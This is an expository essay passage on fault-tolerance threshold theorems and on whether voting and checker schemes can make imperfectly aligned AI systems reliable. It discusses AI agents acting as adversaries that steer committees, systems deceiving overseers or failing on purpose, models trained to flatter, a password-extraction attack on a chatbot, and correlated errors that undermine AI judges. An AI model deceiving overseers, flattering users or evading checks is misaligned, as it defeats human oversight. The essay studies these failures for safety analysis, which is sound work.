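This is a threshold in the strong sense. With von Neumann's repeated votes, the result could never be more reliable than the last gate, and the same limit applies here if noisy gates convert the final answer into a single bit. Aliferis and colleagues therefore assume either that ordinary computation is reliable or that the answer stays encoded.

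Aharonov and Ben-Or, Alexei Kitaev, and Knill and colleagues established the theorem in the late 1990s. Knill and colleagues used a code that corrects only one error per block, while the others used codes that correct at least two. According to Aliferis and colleagues, Knill's group stated the decisive criterion without proving it. The proof is difficult for a code that corrects only one error because an error left over from one gadget can combine with a single fault in the next. Aliferis and colleagues solved this problem by judging each gadget together with the correction steps that precede it.

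The first proofs put the threshold at around one fault in a million operations. Aliferis and colleagues raised the proven figure to 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, or about 27 in a million. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) reported simulations of the surface code, which arranges qubits on a flat grid, with thresholds between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate.

### What the protection costs

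If each gadget contains 100 operations, three levels turn every original gate into a million operations. With p at 0.1% and a threshold of 1%, a computation of a million gates would fail about once in 10,000 runs. A fourth level would require 100 times as many operations, but it would lower the failure rate per gate from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸, so a computation 100 million times as long would have the same chance of failing.

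Because reliability improves much faster than the number of operations grows, the overhead per gate grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. IBM Quantum's *Threshold theorem*, a page from an online course, gives the total size as on the order of N log^c(N) for a computation of N gates, where c is a constant. Although this growth is slow, a million operations per gate is a very large overhead to start from.

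Newer codes need only a constant number of physical qubits for each encoded one. But *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead* (Bharti, Haug and Tanggara, 2026) proved that part of the overhead is unavoidable when one counts both the qubits and how long they are in use. The result holds even in the easy case where the computer only has to store information, noise erases qubits at known places, and recovery is perfect. For example, if each qubit has a 1% chance of erasure per step, storing one qubit's worth of information for a billion steps with a total error of at most 0.1% takes at least six physical qubits on average. With six, the chance of losing all of them in the same step is 10⁻¹², which adds up to about 0.1% over a billion steps. Storing the information for longer takes more qubits. A large memory can share these extra qubits among everything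 it holds, so the added overhead mainly affects small systems that must last a long time.

### How much correlation and malice the theorem allows

Aliferis and colleagues list four assumptions that every proof needs, all with close counterparts in the classical theorems. The noise must stay below a constant however large the computation is, gates must work in parallel, fresh qubits must be supplied throughout the computation to remove the disorder that noise creates, and faults that strike many qubits together must be very rare. We know in more detail how far the last assumption can be relaxed for the quantum theorem than for the classical ones.

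In the basic version, faults occur at random, but an adversary may decide what every faulty gate does and may coordinate them all. This doesn't weaken the result, because the proof depends only on where faults occur, but the adversary must not choose those places. In the example with 100 operations per gadget, a three-level gadget contains a million operations, of which about 1,000 fail when p is 0.1%. If they fail at random, the whole gadget fails only about once in ten billion runs. But eight faults in the right places can be enough to break it, since two failures at one level can cause a failure at the level above. The difference between random and chosen faults matters for AI systems that might fail on purpose.

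Faults need not be fully independent. Aharonov and Ben-Or allow correlations that fade exponentially with distance and time. *Resilience to time-correlated noise in quantum computation* (Bombín, 2016) allows arbitrary correlations in time, as long as the noise is local in space.

Aliferis and colleagues also prove a theorem for what they call local noise, in which all the gates may interact with one shared environment that can store information indefinitely. A fault may therefore depend on faults long ago or far away. The theorem holds if each gate's interaction with the environment is weak enough, but the threshold applies to a fault's amplitude rather than its probability, which is the square of the amplitude. If the threshold amplitude were 10⁻⁴, the fault probability would have to be below 10⁻⁸.

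This limit is much stricter because amplitudes can add up. Suppose 100 gates each turn a qubit slightly too far, with a fault amplitude of 0.001 and so a fault probability of one in a million. If the deviations are unrelated, the probability of a flip is about 0.01%. If they all go in the same direction, the amplitudes add up to 0.1 and the probability is about 1%. A proof has to cover this worst case, even though Aliferis and colleagues think that in practice it would take "a highly implausible conspiracy" for many faults to line up like this.

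Some methods of correction rely more heavily on faults being independent. *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation*, by Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, proves a threshold of 1.04 × 10⁻³, nearly 40 times their other threshold, for a scheme that discards helper states whenever a check finds an error. The proof does not cover strongly correlated adversarial noise, plausibly because discarding states can make faults that are rare overall common among the states that pass.

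Interactions between distant qubits raise a further problem, since every added qubit can disturb all the others. Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill show in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise* that a threshold still exists if the noise on each qubit stays below a constant. *Limitations in quantum computing from resource constraints* (2020) finds that error correction can still help when the noise has too long a range for that. For example, suppose again that the threshold is 1% and p is 0.1%, but that p doubles with every level of encoding because the machine gets bigger. One level lowers the failure rate to 0.04% and two levels lower it to 0.026%, but three levels raise it to 0.17%. Redundancy then improves reliability only up to a point, so there is no threshold in the strong sense.

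### Kalai's objection

The theorem assumes that faults rarely strike many qubits together, and the best-known objection to its relevance disputes this assumption. In *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation* (2005) and later papers, the mathematician Gil Kalai argued that strongly entangled qubits in real quantum computers may tend to fail together. If so, engineers could not avoid the problem by building better parts, because error correction itself depends on entanglement.

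The theorem cannot refute this, because it applies only to noise that meets its conditions. But the result for local noise narrows the disagreement by showing that correlation alone does not ruin fault tolerance. Kalai therefore needs the stronger claim that real noise does not consist of many weak, local disturbances. Knill and colleagues consider local noise a reasonable assumption because physics generally describes nature by local interactions. That is a good reason to expect the conditions to hold, but it does not determine how strong the remaining correlations are in a particular machine. The best test is to build larger codes and see whether they fail less often.

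### What experiments have found

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) carried out this test with superconducting qubits, comparing surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. A code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits and can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so these codes use 17, 49 and 97 qubits and correct one, two and three errors. Below the threshold, increasing the distance by two should divide the error rate by a roughly constant factor, which the team measured as 2.14. At distance 7, the error rate was 0.143% per cycle of correction, and the encoded qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

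This is good evidence against the strongest form of Kalai's objection, at least for machines of about 100 qubits that only store information. *Error Resilience of Fracton Codes and Near Saturation of Code-Capacity Threshold* (2025) cites both Google's experiment and a second report of a surface code below the threshold, so the result does not seem to depend on one laboratory's hardware.

Many large computations need error rates of 10⁻⁹ or less, according to Spencer, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance*, while physical qubits still fail at rates of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Google's team estimated that their design would need a code distance of 27, or 1,457 physical qubits per encoded qubit, to reach an error rate of 10⁻⁶. If the same trend continued, reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about 4,000. Halving the physical error rate would make the distance-27 code about 10,000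 times as reliable.

The ordinary computer that interprets the syndromes also has to keep up with the quantum machine, which completes a cycle every 1.1 microseconds. If the computer falls behind, a backlog grows. In a test at distance 5, the team's fast decoder kept up for a million cycles, but its error rate was 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% for a slower, more accurate decoder that processed the data afterwards.

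The experiments also show how much correlated errors matter. Qubits sometimes "leak" into a state that is neither 0 nor 1, and can then cause errors in their neighbours. Removing leakage at every cycle lowered the rate of detected errors by only 12%, but raised the suppression factor by 35%. The number of detected errors was a poor guide to how well correction would work because it did not show which errors were correlated.

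To look for an error floor, the team ran repetition codes. These protect against either bit flips or phase flips, but not both, so they can reach much lower error rates with the same number of qubits. Between distances 5 and 11, each step divided the error rate by 8.4. Beyond distance 15, the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at around 10⁻¹⁰. The main cause was bursts of errors that struck about once an hour and affected some 30 neighbouring qubits. Even the largest code, at distance 29, can correct at most 14 arbitrary flips. The team recorded six large bursts in 5.5 hours of running time and did not know what caused them.

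An earlier Google processor had reached an error floor of about 10⁻⁶ because high-energy impacts, probably from particles such as cosmic rays, upset many qubits at once every ten seconds or so. The team later lowered the floor by a factor of about 10,000, which it attributes to redesigned qubit junctions that resist such impacts. Adding more qubits of the old kind had not helped, because the impacts were a shared cause of errors.

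## Can a group of imperfectly aligned AI systems be made more reliable than its members?

Under the threshold theorems, a machine can be far more reliable than any of its parts. To apply them to AI, we must decide what counts as a part. The natural choice is one run of a model on one step of a task, because developers can run the same model many times and compare the results. The rest of the comparison follows from this choice, though some of it fits loosely.

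| In a circuit | In a group of AI systems | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Component: a gate | One run of a model on one step | Runs of the same model share its training |
| Fault: a wrong signal | An alignment error in that run | The error can be slight, disputed or deliberate |
| Correct output: fixed by the design | What the overseers intend | Nobody has written this down in full |
| Detection: copies disagree | Copies disagree, a test fails or a checker objects | The checker can make the same mistake |
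| Redundancy: more wires | More runs and more checkers | Runs that talk to each other can spread errors |

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, make a comparison of this kind mathematical by treating a task as a set of linked yes-or-no claims, such as whether each step of a proof is valid. Some agents judge single steps, and others check whether several steps fit together. A passing check clears every step it covers, while a failing check identifies the faulty step only if the network has already cleared all the others. Agents may abstain, checkers may time out and messages may get lost, so the network fills in the gaps over several rounds. The paper derives a threshold that separates large networks that recover from those that leave steps unresolved. The three kinds of failure affect this threshold separately, so no single noise level determines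 whether a network succeeds.

In all these failures, however, no answer arrives. The theory assumes that any answer given is right, and it defines "right" by the standard the checkers apply. It doesn't cover the failures we should worry about most for alignment: a program that passes every test and is still wrong, an agent that confidently asserts something false, and a failure that several agents share.

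### Faithful execution of the wrong function

Research on neural networks with faulty hardware shows how sharply the theorems separate execution errors from specification errors. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, by Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, proves a threshold theorem for networks whose connections sometimes drop out and whose neurons add random noise to their outputs. The construction handles dropped connections with an extension of von Neumann's repetition. It handles the noise with a code adapted from grid cells, brain cells that track an animal's position. These cells represent position at several scales at once, so noise in a few of them barely changes the result.

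If both kinds of fault stay below their thresholds, such a network can compute any logical formula of N gates with an error probability of at most ε. The number of neurons it needs grows only as N times a power of the logarithm of N/ε. This protection from error applies equally to fair formulas and harmful ones, such as a formula that rejects every loan application from one part of town.

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) studied the same problem in language models. They trained thousands of models, with up to about a billion weights, on simulated chips that randomly drop small blocks of a calculation. For each one, they calculated the size of the model on perfect hardware that would predict text equally well. For example, a model with two billion weights on faulty chips that did as well as one with a billion on perfect chips would have a useful capacity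 of one half.

As the models grew, this fraction first fell and then recovered. McCourt and colleagues conjecture that below some threshold fault rate, the fraction stays above a fixed level however large the model gets. They can't confirm this from their data, since the fraction could collapse at larger sizes than they tested. They estimate that a proper test would take about 100 million hours of processor time. Models trained without faults broke down quickly when faults appeared.

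A system succeeds in these experiments if it matches a model running on perfect hardware. If that model flatters its users because its training rewarded flattery, a fault-tolerant version would flatter them just as reliably. The overseers would then face an alignment error even though no fault, in the theorems' sense, had occurred.

Alignment errors can be of either kind. If a model nearly always tells the truth but occasionally lies, for reasons that vary between runs, its lies resemble execution errors, and comparing several runs may expose them. If training taught the model that a certain lie is the right answer, every run will produce that lie, and a vote among the runs will select it.

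### Why a little correction goes a long way

In *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an undated blog post, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that advanced AI systems will be almost immune to bad errors. He starts from the claim that a fairly small amount of error correction is almost as good as an infinite amount. He imagines a transistor that errs 10% of the time. It may take quite a few extra transistors to reduce the error rate to 1% and then to 0.1%, but after that the rate falls exponentially as more are added. Von Neumann's bundles follow this pattern, since the first thousand wires do little to reduce errors and later wires reduce them a great deal.

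Irving thinks people correct their errors unevenly and often too little to reach the threshold. An AI system that designed itself could deliberately apply the threshold theorems to avoid errors whenever it chose to.

The main difficulty, which he raises himself, is that defining an error in loose, human-like thinking may amount to formally specifying the AI. He replies that recognising an error in a thought is often much easier than having the thought, and that correction can work wherever this is so. He bases this on P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. For example, filling in a large sudoku is much harder than checking a finished one.

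This is a good reply for mathematics and much of programming, but it is weaker for alignment. A sudoku is easy to check because its rules define exactly what counts as a solution, and P ≠ NP concerns only problems with such rules. Checking a solution can also be easier than producing one and still be too hard for the overseer. For example, an overseer who would need a year to write a program and a month to verify it might have only an afternoon to review it.

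Irving's post concerns errors that hinder a system in pursuing its own goal. A system with the wrong goal could use the same methods to pursue that goal more reliably.

Irving also considers whether too much correction would stifle creativity by eliminating odd ideas before anyone explores them. He suggests that a system can think loosely most of the time and revisit important decisions more rigorously, as mathematicians do when they turn a hunch into a proof. That seems right, and it would also limit the overhead of correction.

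Correction has the greatest advantage over ordinary improvement at very low error rates. Suppose a program gives the right yes-or-no answer two-thirds of the time, independently on each run, and we run it until one answer is ten votes ahead. This takes about 30 runs on average, and the winning answer is wrong about once in 1,000 cases. Waiting for a lead of 20 takes about 60 runs and reduces the error rate to about one in a million. The error rate falls exponentially with the average number of runs.

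Enlarging a neural network reduces its errors much more slowly. McCourt and colleagues note that a model's prediction error falls as a power of its size and of the amount of training data. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of training computation. Cutting it from one in three to one in 1,000 would then take more than 100,000 times as much computation, and cutting it to one in a million would take more than 100 billion times as much.

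Scaling alone therefore looks like a poor way to get extremely reliable systems, but it can be combined with methods for catching errors. People are not very reliable either, yet they achieve high reliability by consulting each other, trying several approaches and setting up procedures that catch mistakes. A model that could judge which of its conclusions were likely to be wrong could do the same. However, a system trying to deceive its overseers could take the same care to avoid getting caught.

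### Three agents and a vote

In 2016, Paul Christiano considered how voting could make an AI system more reliably aligned, a problem he calls reliability amplification. The problem arose from his plan to build a strong AI system out of many calls to a weaker one. If the strong system makes ten calls, and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. If this construction is repeated a few times, failure becomes almost certain unless something restores reliability between repetitions.

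Christiano models an imperfectly aligned agent as one that acts as an aligned agent would with probability 1 − e and as an adversary with probability e. To make a decision, his scheme samples three such agents and lets them talk. Each then proposes an action and votes for all the proposals it approves of. The group takes the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

If all three agents are aligned, the result is fine. If two or three are adversaries, the group is lost, but the probability of this is only 3e² − 2e³, the same as von Neumann's formula for a wrong majority. That leaves the case of exactly one adversary, which has probability 3e(1 − e)². If f is the chance that the adversary's proposal wins in this case, then

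failure rate = 3e(1 − e)²f + 3e² − 2e³.

If the aligned agents cannot tell a bad proposal from a good one, f is 1/3 and the failure rate stays at about e, so the group is no better than a single agent. If they always can, f is zero and the failure rate falls to about 3e². The table below shows the results when e is 1%. Its last column assumes that each further round replaces every agent with a group of three and that f stays the same.

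| Chance f that a lone adversary wins | Failure rate after one round | Agents needed for a failure rate below one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0% | impossible |
| 10% | 0.32% | 531,441 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 243 |
| 0 | 0.03% | 27 |

When recognition is perfect, each round roughly squares the failure rate, as each level of a concatenated quantum code does. When f is 10%, each round cuts the failure rate to about 30% of its previous value. Each round also triples the number of agents, so the failure rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number. Christiano expected that a constant-factor reduction was more likely than squaring. Such a reduction can still make failure as rare as one likes, but the overhead is no longer modest, so this would not be a threshold in the strong sense.

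Voting is harder to use for a series of decisions than for a single one. Suppose three agents each have a plan for a negotiation, and the vote picks the opening offer from one of these plans. Only the agent that proposed the offer knows what should come next, so if that agent fails later, the other two cannot take over. Christiano therefore requires the agents to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue.

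### How this differs from redundant computing

Ordinary redundancy relies on all the working copies agreeing on one correct answer, but many decisions an AI system faces have a range of good answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies will usually give three different answers, so there is no majority. Unless the copies can recognise each other's good answers as good, no form of voting can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

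The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A committee of two well-meaning people and a malicious superintelligence would not be safe, for example, even though the people have a majority. Unlike a broken gate, which only outputs a wrong signal, an adversary can influence the other agents through discussion. Sampling three agents instead of one roughly triples the chance that an adversary is present. The others can allow for its attempts to mislead them if it is no cleverer than they are, but a much cleverer adversary can steer them towards whichever of their own proposals will fail in a way they cannot foresee.

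Finally, agents that have to criticise each other's proposals within a fixed period have less time to think about their own, so the group may become more reliable but less capable. Von Neumann's gates, by contrast, work just as well when they form part of a larger machine.

This loss matters because Christiano wanted to alternate the two kinds of amplification. Suppose a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R but costs D units of capability, while a round of capability amplification adds D′ units but multiplies the failure rate by R′. After a rounds that add capability and b rounds that restore reliability, capability has grown if aD′ > bD, and failures have become rarer if b log R > a log R′. Both conditions hold if a/b lies between D/D′ and log R/log R′. Such a ratio exists only if

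D′/log R′ > D/log R.

In words, the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost for each unit of reliability gained.

Suppose capability amplification adds two units of capability and makes failure ten times as likely, while reliability amplification removes one unit and makes failure 100 times rarer. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1/2, so the condition holds. One round of each adds a unit of capability and makes failure ten times rarer. Suppose instead that reliability amplification only halves the failure rate, which is roughly what happens if f is 1/6. The right side is then about 3.3, so the condition fails, even though the agents are twice as good as chance at rejecting a bad proposal. Undoing the tenfold increase in failures takes four rounds of reliability amplification, which remove four units of capability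 when capability amplification added only two.

In the best case, where a round reduces e to about 3e², the improvement gets larger as e gets smaller. With the other numbers unchanged, a cycle with one round of each kind turns e into 30e². This has the same form as the failure rate Cp² of a quantum gadget, and the threshold is 1/30, or about 3.3%. If an agent starts with e at 1%, e falls to 0.3% after one cycle and to 0.03% after two, while the agent's capability rises. If e starts at 5%, it rises to 7.5% and then 17%.

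Under these favourable assumptions, Christiano's scheme has a threshold in the strong sense, at least until it reaches the error floor set by the reliability of the people and learning methods behind it. Capability has no agreed unit, so the numbers are only illustrative. Christiano thought it plausible, but by no means certain, that some method of capability amplification would meet the condition.

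### A million steps without an error

Voting already works very well on some tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Models of the time that had to write out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

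Their system, MAKER, uses a separate run of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next run. For each move, the software collects answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted, because these often come from runs in which the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

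Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 99.9%, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
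| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 1 in a trillion | 99.9999% |

In the actual run, MAKER made every move correctly. Three votes were enough for the great majority of moves, although one move took 18 rounds. Even with a much worse model that got one answer in ten wrong, requiring a lead of eight votes, which takes about ten answers per move, would give about a 98% chance of a perfect solution.

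The limit is p = 1/2, and this is a threshold in the strong sense. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for an n-step task grows as n log n, as in von Neumann's construction. But MAKER's problem is easier than von Neumann's, and closer to the telephone call than to the faulty circuit, because ordinary software counts the votes and practically never miscounts.

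The puzzle suits voting in several other ways. Each move has exactly one right answer, so the software can look for identical replies. The position of the disks contains everything the next run needs, which avoids Christiano's problem of private plans. Because the researchers knew the right answer for every position, they could measure p on a sample of moves and choose k before they started.

Dividing the task into single moves was also essential. If each run had to produce 10,000 moves, two runs would rarely agree on all of them, and the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula. It is an open question how many important tasks people can divide this finely.

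Most importantly, the researchers supplied the strategy, and they describe the experiment as a test of execution rather than insight. Their strategy is for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, it would move the tower to the wrong peg, and voting would not catch this specification error because the voters would agree on every one of the 524,287 moves.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing tasks in this way could also make AI safer, because overseers can more easily audit and confine agents that each do one tiny job. The suggestion has merit, but a group can misbehave even if every member behaves well. In Christiano's example, one agent works out what the user wants and another works out which action would best satisfy that description. Each step seems harmless, but together they may make the group pursue a flawed description of the user's wishes single-mindedly, without accepting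 correction, although no member intended this. Voting on each step separately would not reveal the problem.

### When many answers are acceptable

Most requests to an AI system have no single right answer. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol) therefore has models vote on whether to approve an answer, rather than requiring them to produce the same one. One model generates an answer, and several independent checkers each decide whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the model generates new answers until one passes.

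The method was tested on two weaknesses of older models. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave in or made another error in 62 of 100 attempts. With six checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, and each answer cost six to seven times as much as an unchecked one. In the other test, an attacker tried to extract a secret password from a customer service bot built on GPT-3.5. The bot revealed it in 11 of 50 attempts (22%) without checkers, and in 3.2% with six.

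In the maths test, the checkers approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. The paper states that an answer needed four approvals out of six, but its formula gives the predictions it reports only if three were enough. By the same formula, requiring four would lower the failure rate in the maths test from about 15% to about 4% and raise the cost to about nine times that of an unchecked answer.

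This approach avoids the problem in Christiano's example of 99 good answers and one bad one, because the good answers no longer have to match. With checkers as good as those in the maths test, running six checks and requiring three approvals would reduce the failure rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Like Christiano's, this method relies on agents that can recognise a good answer. Irving's point about recognition also applies, so checkers are useful wherever judging an answer is easier than producing it.

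Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with cost if the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. They estimate from a sample of answers that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the maths test and about 160 times as much in the password test. These estimates deserve little trust, because a small sample will almost certainly miss an answer the model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

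Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition their proof depends on with so many possible answers. If even one unsafe answer, however rare, convinces the checkers more often than every safe answer does, adding checkers and requiring more approvals will eventually filter out the safe answers and let the unsafe one through.

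## What if AI systems fail together, or fail on purpose?

A vote among AI systems catches a mistake only if most of the voters avoid it. Copies of one model share all their training, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once from one shared cause.

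Suppose each system fails with probability e, and a fraction b of these failures are common to all the systems while the rest are independent. A majority of three then fails if the common failure occurs, which has probability be, or if at least two systems fail independently. So

failure rate of the group ≈ be + 3((1 − b)e)².

With e at 1% and b at 10%, this gives 0.1% + 0.024%, or about 0.12%, compared with 0.03% if all failures were independent. Only a tenth of each system's failures are shared, but they cause about four-fifths of the group's failures. Larger groups barely help:

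| Number of systems (e = 1%) | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.011% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.010% | 0.100% |

The term b × e is an error floor. Making each system more reliable lowers the floor only proportionally, so halving e halves it. If b stays above zero no matter how many systems we add, there is no threshold in the strong sense. How much voting can help with AI therefore depends heavily on b.

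### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers have argued about b for decades. In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from the same specification, and the programs run side by side and vote. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

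The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

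The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about one in 1,400. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 125 such cases. Eight programs failed at once in two of those cases. The shared failures occurred across both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching.

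About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees, a mistake that the specification did not cause.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch the mistakes peculiar to one program but miss those that programs share. If so, testing lowers e but raises b. This could well happen with AI systems too, if developers train away the failures that their checkers detect and leave the ones that their checkers share.

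The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the programmers had followed no proper method, that testing had been inadequate, and that identical faults had been rare in their own experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in every critics' experiment with published failure rates. They found no evidence that the critics had tested whether programs failed independently, and pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

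On that narrow question, Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument. But voting still helped in their experiment. A majority of three programs failed in about 0.004% of cases on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program, so voting made failure about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, more than 30 times lower still. The observed rate corresponds to a b of roughly 6% in the formula above.

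Measuring b for each new system gets harder as systems get better. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion. Checking this directly would take tens of billions of cases.

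### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how programs can share failures even if their authors never communicate. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. This chance is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. Two programs written separately in the same way both fail with probability θ² on that input, and averaging over all inputs gives

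chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on a random half of these and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of them. Instead, they fail together on 0.25%, 100 times as often.

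Now suppose that each program fails on 60% of the hard inputs. A single program is wrong 0.6% of the time, but a majority of three is wrong 0.65% of the time, and a very large group is wrong on nearly all the hard inputs, or 1%. In the telephone example, voting helped only if the listener misheard less than half the time. The error rate has to be below that threshold for each input separately. A model that is right 99.4% of the time on average may still be wrong more than half the time on the cases that matter most.

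Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to pair a complex system with a very simple one. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

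Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand, and p_B the chance that the simple system contains any fault. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the chance of both failing is at most p_A × p_B. The probabilities can be multiplied because a fault is a property of the simple system's whole design, so a hard input that makes the complex system more likely to fail doesn't change the chance that the simple system contains a fault. The proof conservatively assumes that a simple system with a fault fails whenever the complex one does.

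The assessors may still be wrong about both systems for the same reason, such as a mistake about what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a separate term C, so that the bound becomes roughly

C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C at one in 100,000, P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the result is about two in 100,000. If P_A and P_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000 because of C.

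In 2005, an Airbus A340 came close to disaster because two safeguards relied on the same flawed definition of a healthy computer. Two of the plane's engines stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system judged healthier had lost the ability to send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed.

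### How often language models make the same mistake

Researchers can use large tests to estimate how often language models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

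Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. Buying models from several suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

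A majority vote fails when most of the models choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on questions that models got wrong, 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model did better than the vote, at 90.5%.

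Voting can also give one family of models too much weight. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the same family. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong, which the paper attributes to errors that the related models shared.

Some of the measured agreement comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. In at least some cases, the models agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which may explain part of the correlation among accurate models.

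Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the average correlation between pairs of models, which researchers often use to summarise shared errors, does not fully describe those errors. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, each pair of models fails together on a different question, and no model fails on the fourth. In another, each model fails alone on a different question, and all three fail on the fourth. In both cases, every model gets half the questions wrong and every pair shares exactly one failure. But only the second case includes a question that no method of choosing among the models' answers can get right.

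Chen examined 67 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In mathematics, all the models failed together on 5.2% of problems. This is an error floor, and a standard statistical model of correlated errors, estimated from pairs of models, put it at only 2.3%. On tasks with checkable answers, Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

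Shared errors also make AI systems worse at checking other AI systems. If an AI judge would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

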